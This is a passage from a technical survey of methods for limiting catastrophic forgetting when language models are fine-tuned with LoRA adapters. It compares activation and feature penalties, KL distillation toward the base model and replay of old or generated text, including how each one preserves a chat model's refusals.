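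When Mukhoti and colleagues applied the penalty only to satellite images, features for everyday objects and traffic signs also stayed close to the original, which is encouraging for anyone without old data. However, they retrained a linear classifier on the features before each accuracy test, so they measured whether the features still contained the information needed to classify the images. A chat model is used without this retraining, so it could stop refusing harmful requests even if its features still distinguished them from harmless ones. LDIFS later failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a language model misbehave more broadly.

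*GeRe* (2025) loosens the requirement for an exact match. It runs a small set of general texts through the base model and uses thresholds to class each activation as positive, negative or inactive. A margin loss then keeps activations in their original class during training.

### Which drift does harm

Wu trained a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. In one version, Wu kept training the same LoRA adapter, and in another, Wu merged a new adapter into the model after each language. Wu measured drift as the change in the vector entering the output layer, relative to its original size.

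| | Base model | Shared adapter | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on mathematics prompts | – | 97% | 64% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 55.5% | 25.0% | 73.4% |
| Drift on earlier languages' prompts | – | 38% | 30% |
| Rise in error on earlier languages | – | 0.300 | 0.157 |

Large changes in activations can evidently help or harm. The merged version's activations on mathematics prompts changed by 64%, and it solved more problems than before. Much of the improvement came from formatting, since the number of answers the grader couldn't parse fell from 56 to 33 out of 128. With the shared adapter, that number rose to 96.

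Drift predicted forgetting much better when it was measured on a language's own prompts, relative to the model just after it had learned that language. The rank correlation between this drift and the rise in error was 0.85, and 0.71 in a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B. These figures also include a third method, which trains a lookup table instead of an adapter, and each comes from a single training run. Still, they are some evidence for computing an activation penalty on text that elicits the behaviour to be kept.

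The direction of drift matters too. Let u_y and u_c be the output layer's weights for two candidate tokens, and let e be the drift in the vector that enters it. If the output layer is frozen, the gap between the tokens' scores changes by exactly

(u_y − u_c)·e

Drift at right angles to u_y − u_c, however large, does not affect the choice between the two tokens. Asif and Amiri were similarly selective, penalising only changes along refusal directions.

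### Function vectors

In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Jiang, Jiang and colleagues chose which activations to protect by testing their causal effect. They gave a model prompts containing worked examples of a task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then inserted each average into the model as it processed prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. The task's function vector is the sum of the averages from the ten heads with the largest effect.

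Jiang and colleagues found that as models learned new tasks, performance on old tasks tended to fall when those tasks' function vectors changed and recover when the vectors moved back. Neither distance in weights nor similarity in the last layer's activations tracked forgetting well. The result for activations seems to contradict Wu, but Wu compared activations input by input, whereas Jiang and colleagues first summed them over a whole test set, so changes on individual inputs could cancel out.

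Adding an old task's original function vector back into the trained model restored much of the lost performance. On one common-sense test the average gain was 7.3 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model still has the old skill but no longer activates it at the right time.

Their remedy adds two terms to the training loss. The first is the squared change in the ten heads' outputs on the new task's inputs:

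Σ ‖h_old(x) − h(x)‖²

The second is a KL term that pulls the model's predictions toward those of the previous model with the new task's function vector added. Neither requires old data.

They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on six of the TRACE tasks. With plain LoRA, its average on general tests with five worked examples in each prompt fell from 54.4 to 38.1. With the two extra terms, it fell only to 54.3. The terms also raised the final average on the TRACE tasks from 41.2 to 53.3. Adding them to EWC raised the general score from 48.0 to 54.0 but lowered the TRACE average from 54.2 to 45.5.

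These figures need some caution because the general tests had only 190 questions each. The reported gains also imply that, with the terms added, EWC and O-LoRA have identical scores to two decimal places on all three TRACE measures, so at least one of those rows probably contains an error.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are hard to interpret because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to untangle them. It learns a dictionary of F directions wᵢ and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

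h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

Here b is a constant vector. Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and most are zero for any given token. Features respond to a single recognisable concept more often than individual neurons do.

In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) used these features to decide what an adapter may change. They worked with Gemma-2 9B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 dimensions, and public autoencoders with 16,384 features at each of three layers.

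They first run the new task's data through the base model and average each feature's strength, scaled so that the largest average is 1. Features with similar directions probably have similar effects, so each one also receives part of the scores of its ten nearest neighbours. The result is a relevance mᵢ between 0 and 1. During training, dᵢ is the average absolute change in feature i from its value in the base model, and two limits apply to it:

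dᵢ ≤ ε_s for features to preserve

dᵢ ≥ ε_p mᵢ for features the task uses

The first limit is a maximum amount of drift. The second is a minimum, which prevents the model from preserving everything and learning nothing. It requires a feature to change, but the task's own loss determines the direction. Ning and colleagues set both limits from the drift they observed when training on the first task without a penalty.

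To turn the budget into a loss, they give each feature a multiplier μ that charges for going over it, and subtract a quadratic cost so that μ stays finite. The best μ has a closed form:

max over μ ≥ 0 of [μ(d − ε_s) − aμ²] = max(0, d − ε_s)²/(4a)

The right-hand side is a squared hinge, which is zero within the budget and grows quadratically beyond it. With a budget of 0.2, a drift of 0.1 costs nothing and a drift of 0.5 costs 0.09 (before scaling). Treating the floor in the same way gives the full loss:

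L = L_new + (β/F) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, dᵢ − ε_s)² + (α/F) Σᵢ max(0, ε_p mᵢ − dᵢ)²

EWC is the special case in which the features are the weights, pᵢ is the Fisher importance, the budget is zero and there is no floor.

The version that stores no data uses pᵢ = 1 − mᵢ and measures drift only on the new task's text, so it protects the features that the new task doesn't use. The replay version stores activations from 200 training sequences per earlier task and limits changes to every feature on those sequences.

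The version without stored data has two weaknesses for preserving a chat model's behaviour. Like distillation on the new task's texts, it does little to protect refusals if those texts contain no harmful requests. And if the new data consists of conversations, the features behind instruction following will count as relevant to the new task, so the method leaves them largely unprotected and the floor pushes them to change. The replay version could avoid both problems if the stored text contained examples of the behaviour to be kept, but Ning and colleagues stored only text from earlier tasks in the sequence.

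### Results on TRACE

Ning and colleagues trained rank-256 adapters on all eight TRACE tasks. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation of the final score. Retention is retained accuracy averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Final average | Retention | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected LoRA | 0.379 ± 0.032 | 69.3% | 0.564 |
| EWC | 0.524 ± 0.016 | 89.6% | 0.584 |
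| Replaying 2% of old examples | 0.534 ± 0.009 | 92.0% | 0.577 |
| Features, no stored data | 0.539 ± 0.015 | 93.2% | 0.580 |
| Features with replay | 0.559 ± 0.009 | 97.0% | 0.570 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 ± 0.025 | 95.6% | 0.591 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 ± 0.008 | 96.5% | 0.648 |

*SAE-FD* also stores old activations, but it penalises any change in their autoencoder features, with no budget or floor. O-LoRA, which uses a separate adapter for each task, outperformed the other methods by a wide margin, mostly because it learned the tasks better initially.

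Both parts of the loss seem to help. In single runs, the final score was 0.351 with neither part, 0.385 with the floor alone, 0.480 with the budget alone and 0.538 with both.

On a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, the replay version scored 0.620 and SAE-FD scored 0.519. About 85% of that gap came from two of the ten tasks, so the replay version's advantage is less general than it appears from the averages. Without stored data, the feature method scored 0.501, EWC 0.477 and unprotected LoRA 0.482, with standard deviations of 0.010 to 0.023.

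All these scores cover only the tasks in the sequence. They don't show whether either model kept its general instruction following or its refusals.

### Are weights the wrong place for a constraint?

Ning and colleagues argue that weight penalties are too imprecise for language models because each weight serves many unrelated concepts. The fairest test compares EWC with the feature method that stores no data. On Gemma, the feature method led by 0.015, which is within the variation between runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.575 against EWC's 0.564, but EWC retained more (97.3% against 93.0%) and learned less (plasticity of 0.578 against 0.620). Unprotected LoRA retained 91.8%, so the feature method prevented little forgetting on Llama.

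Ning and colleagues also varied EWC's strength on Gemma. At λ = 100, the value they chose, the model retained 89.6% with a plasticity of 0.584. At λ = 10,000 it retained 99.1%, but plasticity fell to 0.412. They take this as evidence that no strength gives both high retention and high plasticity. But they tried only powers of ten, so the best setting could lie between 100 and 1,000. They tuned the floor's weight α more finely, in steps of two.

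Their EWC was probably also a weak version. They don't state whether it penalised A and B separately or the product BA, but their storage figures suggest it penalised them separately. They count 864 million trainable parameters, which is the total number of entries in A and B for rank-256 adapters on every linear layer of Gemma-2 9B. Penalising the product would require an importance value for each of the roughly 8.3 billion entries in the full matrices. Zheng and colleagues gained 1.5 points by penalising the product, which equals EWC's deficit on Gemma, but their gain was on image classification and may not carry over to TRACE.

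Two further tests examine the weights more directly. In the separability test, Ning and colleagues took the 5% of features most active on each of two tasks and the 5% of neurons with the highest Fisher importance for each. They trained a linear classifier to predict which task a feature or neuron belonged to from its output direction. The classifier scored 0.87 to 0.88 for features and 0.50 for neurons, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

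This shows that features for the same task tend to point in similar directions. A weight penalty instead requires the two tasks to depend on different weights, which can be true even if the neurons' directions show no pattern.

The collateral-constraint test measures how much protecting one task also restricts another. Ning and colleagues measured how far each feature's direction overlaps with the output directions of the neurons that matter for task A. Task B's features overlapped 91% as much as task A's own on TRACE, and 96% as much on the biomedical tasks. When they protected features instead of neurons, the ratios were 43% and 61%. This is better evidence that protecting neurons is indiscriminate. But EWC here acted on the entries of the adapter matrices A and B, which neither test examined. EWC also only penalises changes in weights, so the features those weights can affect may still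 change.

SAE-FD also tests whether the autoencoder is necessary by comparing its method with matching the raw activations of the same layer. The autoencoder raised the final TRACE average from 51.3% to 53.5% with Vicuna-7B, but only from 56.8% to 57.1% with Mistral-7B. The Mistral gain is smaller than the difference between that 57.1% and the 57.8% the paper reports elsewhere for the same method and model. However, the autoencoder did reduce Mistral's forgetting from 3.3 to 1.5 points.

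The evidence for penalising changes in activations on stored examples is therefore stronger than the evidence for abandoning weight penalties. Penalising changes in raw activations is a sensible first attempt, and an autoencoder is worth adding only if it improves results enough to justify the extra resources it needs.

### Costs and the choice of layers

Ning and colleagues measured these costs for Gemma-2 9B on one GPU:

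| Method | Seconds per step | GPU memory | Storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected LoRA | 1.70 | 30.0 GB | – |
| EWC | 1.80 | 37.3 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Features, no stored data | 1.88 | 31.7 GB | 197 KB |
| Features with replay | 2.26 | 33.8 GB | 1.4 GB |
| SAE-FD | 6.54 | 35.2 GB | 1.4 GB |

The extra forward passes add fairly little time, except in SAE-FD. EWC's storage looks especially large because the adapters have rank 256. At rank 16, EWC would need about 0.4 GB to store the importances and old values for A and B.

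A suitable autoencoder may be harder to find. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the public ones reproduced only about 57% of the variation in activations on the TRACE data, so Ning and colleagues trained their own, which reproduced about 90%. A poor autoencoder can miss changes that matter. Each autoencoder also fits one layer of one model, so a new base model requires finding or training another.

The choice of layer determines which adapter weights the penalty can restrain. Ning and colleagues' replay version penalises changes at layer 31 of Gemma's 42. Adapters in later layers don't affect those activations, so the penalty doesn't restrain them, and they can still change how the model uses the preserved features. A penalty at the last layer can restrain every adapter, but Mukhoti and colleagues found that penalising only the last layer was insufficient. Penalising several layers, including one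 near the end, is safer.

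## Matching the base model's outputs: distillation and KL penalties

A penalty on changes in the model's predictions doesn't require choosing a layer, because every adapter affects the final token probabilities. It also allows activations to change in ways that don't alter the predictions. Learning without Forgetting is based on this kind of penalty, which carries over to adapters more easily than EWC does because token probabilities mean the same thing whether training changes every weight, a LoRA product or a prefix. The most important choice is the text on which the user compares the base and fine-tuned models.

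### Switching the adapter off

Distillation trains the new model to match the predictions of the old one, called the teacher. In full fine-tuning, this normally means storing a second model. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, describe the usual procedure for small image networks. It saves a frozen copy of the network before each task and runs every batch through both the copy and the network being trained. For an 8-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, the copy would take another 16 GB.

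As with activation penalties, training an adapter doesn't require a separate copy of the base model, because skipping BA gives the base model's output. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* temporarily switches off every adapter in a model. Its documentation gives the example of DPO, a method of training on human preferences that also needs the base model as a reference. With a prefix, leaving out the extra keys and values also gives the base model's output.

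One training step then looks like this:

1. Run a batch of new-task examples with the adapter on and compute the ordinary error, L_new.
2. Take a batch of comparison texts, switch the adapter off, and compute the base model's next-token probabilities p₀ at every position. This pass needs no gradients.
3. Switch the adapter on and run the same texts to get its probabilities p.
4. Compute the divergence between p₀ and p at each position and average the results to get D.
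5. Update A and B to reduce L_new + λD.

LoRA starts with B at zero, so D and its gradient are zero at first, and the penalty acts only once training moves B away from zero. The method requires the adapter to stay separate from the base weights. If a user merges each adapter before training the next, switching off the new one gives the merged model, which may already have forgotten something.

Li and Hoiem recorded the teacher's outputs once, before training. This takes little storage for an image classifier with 1,000 labels, but Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Recording full distributions for 10 million tokens of text at 16 bits per probability would take about 2.6 TB, so recomputing them is usually easier.

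Distillation can also match outputs other than token probabilities, such as similarity scores. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* applies Learning without Forgetting to a search model trained with LoRA. It converts the frozen model's similarity scores for one correct result and several wrong ones into a probability distribution for the trained model to match. It softens both models' distributions with a temperature of T = 2 and multiplies the KL divergence between them by T² to compensate for the smaller gradients that softening produces.

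### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the penalty has two versions. Forward KL is the divergence defined earlier, KL(p₀‖p). Reverse KL swaps the two models:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/p₀(v))

Forward KL weights each token by the base model's probability, so it mainly penalises the adapted model for giving low probability to tokens that the base model often produces. Reverse KL uses the adapted model's own probability as the weight, and therefore mainly penalises new behaviour that is unlikely under the base model.

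Suppose the base model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.95 and the adapted model refuses it with probability 0.60. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, the divergences are

forward: 0.95 log(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.40) = 0.33

reverse: 0.60 log(0.60/0.95) + 0.40 log(0.40/0.05) = 0.56

Both are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training responds to the slope of the penalty rather than its size. If a single score sets the refusal probability through the usual logistic curve, the slopes with respect to that score are

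forward: p − p₀

reverse: p(1 − p)[log(p/p₀) − log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

At a refusal probability of 0.60, forward KL pulls the score back with a strength of 0.35 and reverse KL with 0.61. At 0.01, the strengths are 0.94 for forward KL and 0.07 for reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore resists a moderate loss of refusals more strongly than forward KL, but does little to restore a refusal that has almost disappeared.

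*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing forward KL with reverse KL lowered accuracy when models were taught recent news or how to use software tools. The teacher is the model with the correct answer in its prompt, so KL is used for teaching instead of for preserving old behaviour. The drop in accuracy may be partly because reverse KL has little effect on tokens to which the student gives almost no probability.

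The direction also affects how much the penalty interferes with learning. Suppose the user measures the penalty on the new task's own text, so that L_new and D act on the same tokens. If the base model gives the correct token probability a, the sum of the error and the forward penalty is smallest when the adapted model's probability is

(1 + λa)/(1 + λ)

Reverse KL has no such simple formula, but the best probability is easy to compute numerically. With λ = 0.1, the results are:

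| Base model's probability for the correct token | Best probability, forward KL | Best probability, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 89% |
| 0.0001% | 91% | 69% |

Forward KL sets nearly the same ceiling for all three tokens. Reverse KL hardly restrains learning a phrase that was already plausible under the base model, but it seriously hinders learning one that had almost no probability, such as the name of a new product.

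A theoretical result might seem to favour reverse KL for preventing forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model that produces an old behaviour with probability β and a new one otherwise. When the two behaviours don't overlap, training on new data alone, which is a forward KL objective, minimises log(1/(1 − β)) plus a term that doesn't depend on β. The minimum is at β = 0, so the old behaviour disappears however well the model had learned it. Reverse KL toward a target that contains a share α of the old behaviour has its minimum at β = α, so the old behaviour survives.

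However, the comparison changes the target as well as the direction. Their formula for forward KL toward the same mixed target is

α log(α/β) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − β))

plus terms that don't depend on β, and this too is smallest at β = α. A model keeps the old behaviour in either direction if the target contains it. They also show that mixing a share of old samples into the data for ordinary fine-tuning preserves the same share of old behaviour, which is the case for replay.

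### Choosing the inputs

On ordinary task data, such as questions about drilling reports, the base and adapted models might both refuse with probability 0.001. The divergence for this behaviour is then zero in both directions, so the penalty does not reflect the fall in refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 60%, whatever the value of λ.

A few relevant examples in a large collection don't help much. If one comparison text in 1,000 is a harmful request, its divergence of 0.33 nats adds only 0.00033 nats to the average. If the models differ only at the first token of a 100-token refusal, averaging over tokens divides the divergence by another 100. This is one reason some safety methods give extra weight to the tokens that decide a refusal.

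*TMS* (2026) makes the dependence on inputs precise. For any score between 0 and 1, such as whether the model refuses, the average change on a set of prompts is at most

E √(2 KL(p‖p₀))

where p and p₀ are now distributions over whole responses and the average E is over the same prompts. A divergence of 0.005 nats on every harmful request in a set therefore guarantees that the refusal rate on that set changes by no more than 10 percentage points. The bound gives no guarantee for other prompts. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar bound for small updates, again with the KL measured on the old task's prompts. On training data the link is less dependable, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that more KL there went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another.

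**New-task text** requires no extra data collection, and it can work when the old and new tasks are similar. Li and Hoiem measured how much accuracy on an old image task fell after training on a new one. The last column shows the results when the network also trained on the old task's data.

| Old task → new task | Plain fine-tuning | Distillation on new images | Training with old data |
|---|---|---|---|
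| Objects → similar objects | 1.7 points | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scenes → bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Objects → handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

Distillation prevented about half the loss in the first two cases but only 28% in the last, where the new images had nothing in common with the old ones. In that case the network lost almost nothing when it had the old data, so it could have kept its old accuracy, but the new images were poor inputs for preserving it.

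Results for language models also suggest that soft targets on new-task text offer little protection. When Zhu and colleagues trained four models to use software tools, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average on five general tests by 2.0 to 5.0 points. Their method reduced that loss by only 0.04 to 0.8 points. Their teacher received the answer and was slowly updated toward the student during training, so a fixed base model might protect more. But a fixed base model would also interfere with learning more directly, because its targets would conflict with the new data on the tokens the adapter has to learn.

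**Old or general text** protects a wider range of behaviour and conflicts less with the new task. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version without a KL term. The company was training Qwen3-8B on internal documents and didn't have the model's original data, so it had the original Qwen3-8B answer prompts from a public collection of chats and instructions, then mixed the answers into training. Training on text sampled from the base model minimises forward KL toward it, so this method is both distillation and a form of replay.

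A penalty computed on general text can still miss rare behaviour, as the example with one harmful request in 1,000 shows. It also works against any change that the user wants everywhere. If a company wants shorter answers or a different tone in all conversations, a penalty on ordinary chats will pull the adapter back toward the old style.

**Prompts that elicit the behaviour** address the problem most directly. To preserve refusals, a user can collect harmful requests, let the base model answer them, and compare the two models at each token of those answers. In the example, the penalty now measures the full 0.33 nats. The prompts should vary in wording, language and length, because the adapted model could keep refusing the requests in the set while complying with others.

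Such prompts do little to preserve other abilities, and they can block changes that the user wants. A hospital may need frank answers about lethal drug doses, which the base model usually refuses to give, so it would have to leave those questions out of the comparison set. A sensible design uses both general text and eliciting prompts, each with its own average and its own λ, so that the many general texts don't outweigh the few harmful requests.

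### Forgetting in a few output directions

In June 2026, a new theory offered a reason to constrain outputs rather than weights. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, derived a formula that predicts how training on a new task will shift the old predictions before that training starts:

Δf_old = −K_cross K_new⁻¹ r

Here r holds the network's initial errors on the new examples. K_new measures how much learning from one new example changes the prediction for another, and K_cross measures how much it changes the predictions for old examples. For a model with one weight, f = wx, an old input of 1 and a new input of 2 give K_new = 2 × 2 = 4 and K_cross = 1 × 2 = 2. If the new prediction starts 4 too low, r is −4 and the formula gives a shift of 2 in the old prediction. This is correct because w must rise by 2 to fix the new prediction, which raises the old prediction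 by the same amount.

With many old examples and several outputs for each, Δf_old is a long vector. In a test on handwritten digits, it had 500 entries, but one direction accounted for 78% of its squared length and four directions for 90%. When Hidekel and Raviv replaced the real errors with random ones of the same size, it took 217 directions to reach 90%. The concentration therefore depends on what the new task requires the network to change.

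They then penalised shifts only along the most vulnerable directions, which they computed from stored old examples. The table shows final accuracy after five tasks whose classes share one output layer. Distillation here also uses stored old examples, unlike Li and Hoiem's version.

| Method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.7% | 17.5% |
| EWC | 19.8% | 18.7% |
| Replay | 56.7% | 21.5% |
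| Distillation | 80.3% | 29.0% |
| Vulnerable directions only | 77.9% | 32.0% |

EWC failed even though it protected the right weights. Its importance values matched the weights' influence on the vulnerable directions almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.996. But it roughly halved the shift in every direction, whereas the targeted penalty nearly eliminated the shift in the vulnerable ones. The targeted penalty also did better than distillation when few examples were stored. On the digits, it scored 71.8% with 20 stored examples, compared with 67.1% for distillation. With 200 examples, distillation did better, scoring 92.4% compared with 88.3% for the targeted penalty.

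The formula is exact only if training updates just a final linear layer on top of a frozen network, uses squared error, and runs until it reaches the minimum. LoRA does not meet the first condition, because its update is a product of two trained matrices and the effect passes through nonlinear layers, so for LoRA the formula is an approximation near the starting point. Language models also train with cross-entropy instead of squared error. All the experiments used image classifiers.

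EWC's failure also depended on the shared output layer. When each photograph task had its own output layer, EWC scored 88.4%, close to distillation's 89.2% and well above the 79.2% without protection. A language model also has a single output layer, but new documents mostly reuse the same tokens as old ones. Old and new outputs therefore probably compete less than in these tests, where each task introduced new classes.

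The theory also counts more against EWC's diagonal approximation than against weight penalties in general. When the formula is exact, the squared shift in the old outputs is itself a quadratic penalty on the weights and, like the full Fisher penalty, includes the interactions between weights that EWC's diagonal leaves out. Chen and Garner likewise found that a Kronecker-factored penalty, which keeps more of these interactions, preserved more than EWC. But a richer constraint on the weights isn't enough by itself. In another image test, gradient projection reached only about 10% accuracy, the same as EWC, while both output penalties reached about 40%.

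### When a KL penalty did not help

The strongest evidence against output penalties is in the appendix to Subspace Tuning, the method that restricts training to the weakest 1% of singular directions. Chavan and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on finance or science data, using three strengths of a reverse KL penalty toward the base model. The base model averaged 78.0% on the five tests of old abilities.

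| λ | Finance: new task | Finance: old abilities | Science: new task | Science: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4% | 23.6% | – | – |
| 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2% | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3% | 79.7% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% | 64.3% |

On finance, the two weaker penalties barely changed forgetting, and the strongest reduced learning while making forgetting much worse. Chavan and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty does not reliably prevent forgetting. The science results are harder to interpret because they include no run without the penalty. In the paper's main comparison, the programming score was 36.6% after plain fine-tuning on science, compared with 77.4% in the KL experiments with λ = 0.1. But the score was already 60.4% with λ = 0.001, which is almost no penalty, so much of the gap may come from other differences between the runs.

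The inputs used to compute the KL penalty could explain much of its failure. Chavan and colleagues measured the KL only on the response tokens of the new-task data. Worked answers to finance questions contain no Python functions to complete and few unusual formatting instructions, so the penalty could barely reflect the loss of those abilities. It also constrained the same tokens that the model was supposed to learn. On general text from Wikipedia, Subspace Tuning kept the model two to four times closer to the base model in KL than unconstrained training did. Good retention therefore went together with low divergence on general text, which the penalty did not target.

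The direction of the KL matters less here, because forward KL on the same finance answers would also have missed changes that appear only on other prompts. Reverse KL may have contributed to the loss of learning at λ = 0.1, since it strongly penalizes tokens to which the base model gave very low probability. Either direction would have had little effect at the two weaker settings.

Reverse KL has also worked with general chat prompts as inputs. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then sampled the trained model's answers to chat prompts and used reverse KL to pull them toward the original model. The instruction-following score recovered. This shows that reverse KL can restore old behaviour, but training on the model's own answers may also have helped, as may using a separate stage in which the new-task error no longer opposed the KL penalty.

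Chavan and colleagues also tested a KL repair stage after ordinary fine-tuning, with better results than their penalty during training:

| Training data | Old abilities, before → after repair | New task, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 55.5% → 70.3% | 77.6% → 68.4% |
| Finance | 23.7% → 22.5% | 72.3% → 72.2% |
| Pathology | 34.7% → 73.7% | 80.4% → 77.6% |
| Medicine | 36.3% → 75.3% | 72.9% → 71.6% |

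The repair recovered most of the lost ability in three of the four domains but lowered new-task scores by 1 to 9 points. Finance didn't improve, so the earlier penalty may have failed there for reasons beyond the choice of inputs. With λ = 0.1, the finance model also scored below the untouched model's 70.5% on the new task. A penalty that keeps a model close to the base model shouldn't by itself make it worse than the base model on both old and new tasks, so this result suggests a problem with the optimisation, such as too high a learning rate.

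None of these experiments varies the KL direction and the inputs separately with an adapter, so the explanation remains an inference. To preserve refusals, the most reasonable first attempt is forward KL on harmful requests and general chats, with λ tuned at equal performance on the new task. If the adapter then learns too little, the comparison set may contain text on which the new task is meant to change the model's outputs, which is worth checking before weakening the penalty.

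## Replaying old or generated data

A KL penalty needs text on which to compare the two models. A user can also train on this text directly, which is called replay. Like a KL penalty, replay works with adapters almost unchanged, because it acts through the loss, which depends on the model's predictions and not on which parameters are trained.

### Setting up replay

The user chooses a source of old text, how much of it to use, and a loss to apply to it. The objective is

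L = L_new + λL_replay

If the user instead shuffles old examples into the new data so that they make up a share p of the combined set, the average loss is (1 − p)L_new + pL_replay. This gives the two losses the same relative weight as setting λ = p/(1 − p). A 5% share corresponds to a λ of about 0.05, and a 91% share to a λ of about 10.

The old examples should be spread through training. *UniMem* (2026) describes a LoRA baseline that replaces 10% of the new samples with random old ones and inserts them at roughly even intervals. Replacing new samples keeps training time constant, but the adapter trains on fewer of them.

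### Prediction or KL on the replayed text

The loss on replayed text can be ordinary next-token prediction or the KL divergence from the base model's predictions. The choice matters most when someone else wrote the text. If the text comes from a distribution q, the average prediction loss is

H(q) + KL(q‖p)

where p is the adapted model's distribution and H(q), the entropy of q, doesn't depend on the adapter. The loss is smallest when the model matches q. For text sampled from the base model, q is the base model's own distribution, so prediction and forward KL have the same gradient on average. For other text, prediction pulls the model toward a different distribution, even before the new task has changed anything. KL is zero until the adapter changes the model's predictions.

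Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared the KL and prediction losses. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general text, then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematics with λ = 10. The model forgot least with KL and only slightly more with prediction, whether the replayed text was real or sampled from the model itself. They attribute the difference to noise, because the prediction loss counts only the sampled token as correct, whereas KL uses the base model's full distribution.

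The choice mattered more for a released chat model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they replayed text from another model's pretraining set. Replaying this text with the prediction loss caused more forgetting than no replay. KL on the same text almost eliminated forgetting, and it worked equally well on text that Llama had generated.

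LoRA appears in these experiments only as a baseline without replay. It learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, but every method in that comparison used the same low learning rate, which may not have suited LoRA.

### Capacity and learning rate

Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no spare capacity for new information. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters on English text and then on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at either language only by getting worse at the other. Developers often train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run, so this limit could affect the models that people most often adapt.

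Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but halving it roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same new-task loss. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and finish much sooner while avoiding most of the forgetting. That would be useful for LoRA, which often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, but they did not test this with LoRA.

### Replay with LoRA

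Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test with adapters in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained rank-32 adapters for four Qwen2.5 chat models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of tasks such as writing headlines. For replay, they added one passage of public web text per new example and trained on it with the prediction loss. They also tried a reverse KL penalty defined on the new task's text. Forgetting is the average drop in points on six tests, including instruction following. The new-task gain is measured in points of similarity to reference answers.

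| Protection | Forgetting | New-task gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| KL, strength 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL, strength 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Replay and KL, strength 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and KL, strength 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replay alone prevented about two thirds of the forgetting and barely affected learning. More replay helped little, as forgetting was 4.6 points with three passages per example and 4.9 with seven. The prediction loss on other people's text clearly helped here, unlike in the Verilog experiment, possibly because plain training did so much damage that even an imperfect substitute for the old data was an improvement. The KL penalty also did far better than Chavan and colleagues' similar penalty on finance data, so it is worth trying even when the user has only new-task text.

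Without protection, the smallest model lost 9.3 points and the largest lost 20.9. Marek and colleagues found instead that larger models forget less when they start from the same pretraining loss. Riemer and colleagues chose their learning rate from trial runs on the 3-billion-parameter model, and it may have been too high for the larger models.

*GAIN* compares replay with EWC on a GPT-2 adapter. EWC limited the rise in error on earlier text domains to 3.3%. Replaying text at every fourth training step, from just 16 stored sequences per earlier domain, reduced error on those domains by 13.7%. Error on the new domain fell by 22.4% with replay, slightly less than with EWC.

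### Retaining facts

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, argue that weight penalties only slow the loss of old facts. They analysed a one-layer transformer that stores facts as associations between tokens and possible answers. Training on new facts alone eventually makes these associations match the new data, whatever their starting values. Replay changes the data that the model has to match. If new text makes up a share α of the mix, the answer frequencies for each token become

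α × (new frequencies) + (1 − α) × (old frequencies)

so the old facts remain part of the solution.

A quadratic penalty normally changes the solution too. If the new data pulls a weight toward 1 and the penalty pulls it toward 0, the loss ½(θ − 1)² + (k/2)θ² is smallest at 1/(1 + k), not at 1. The argument therefore also assumes that the penalty gives almost no importance to some of the weights each fact depends on, so those weights can still move freely and the fact is lost.

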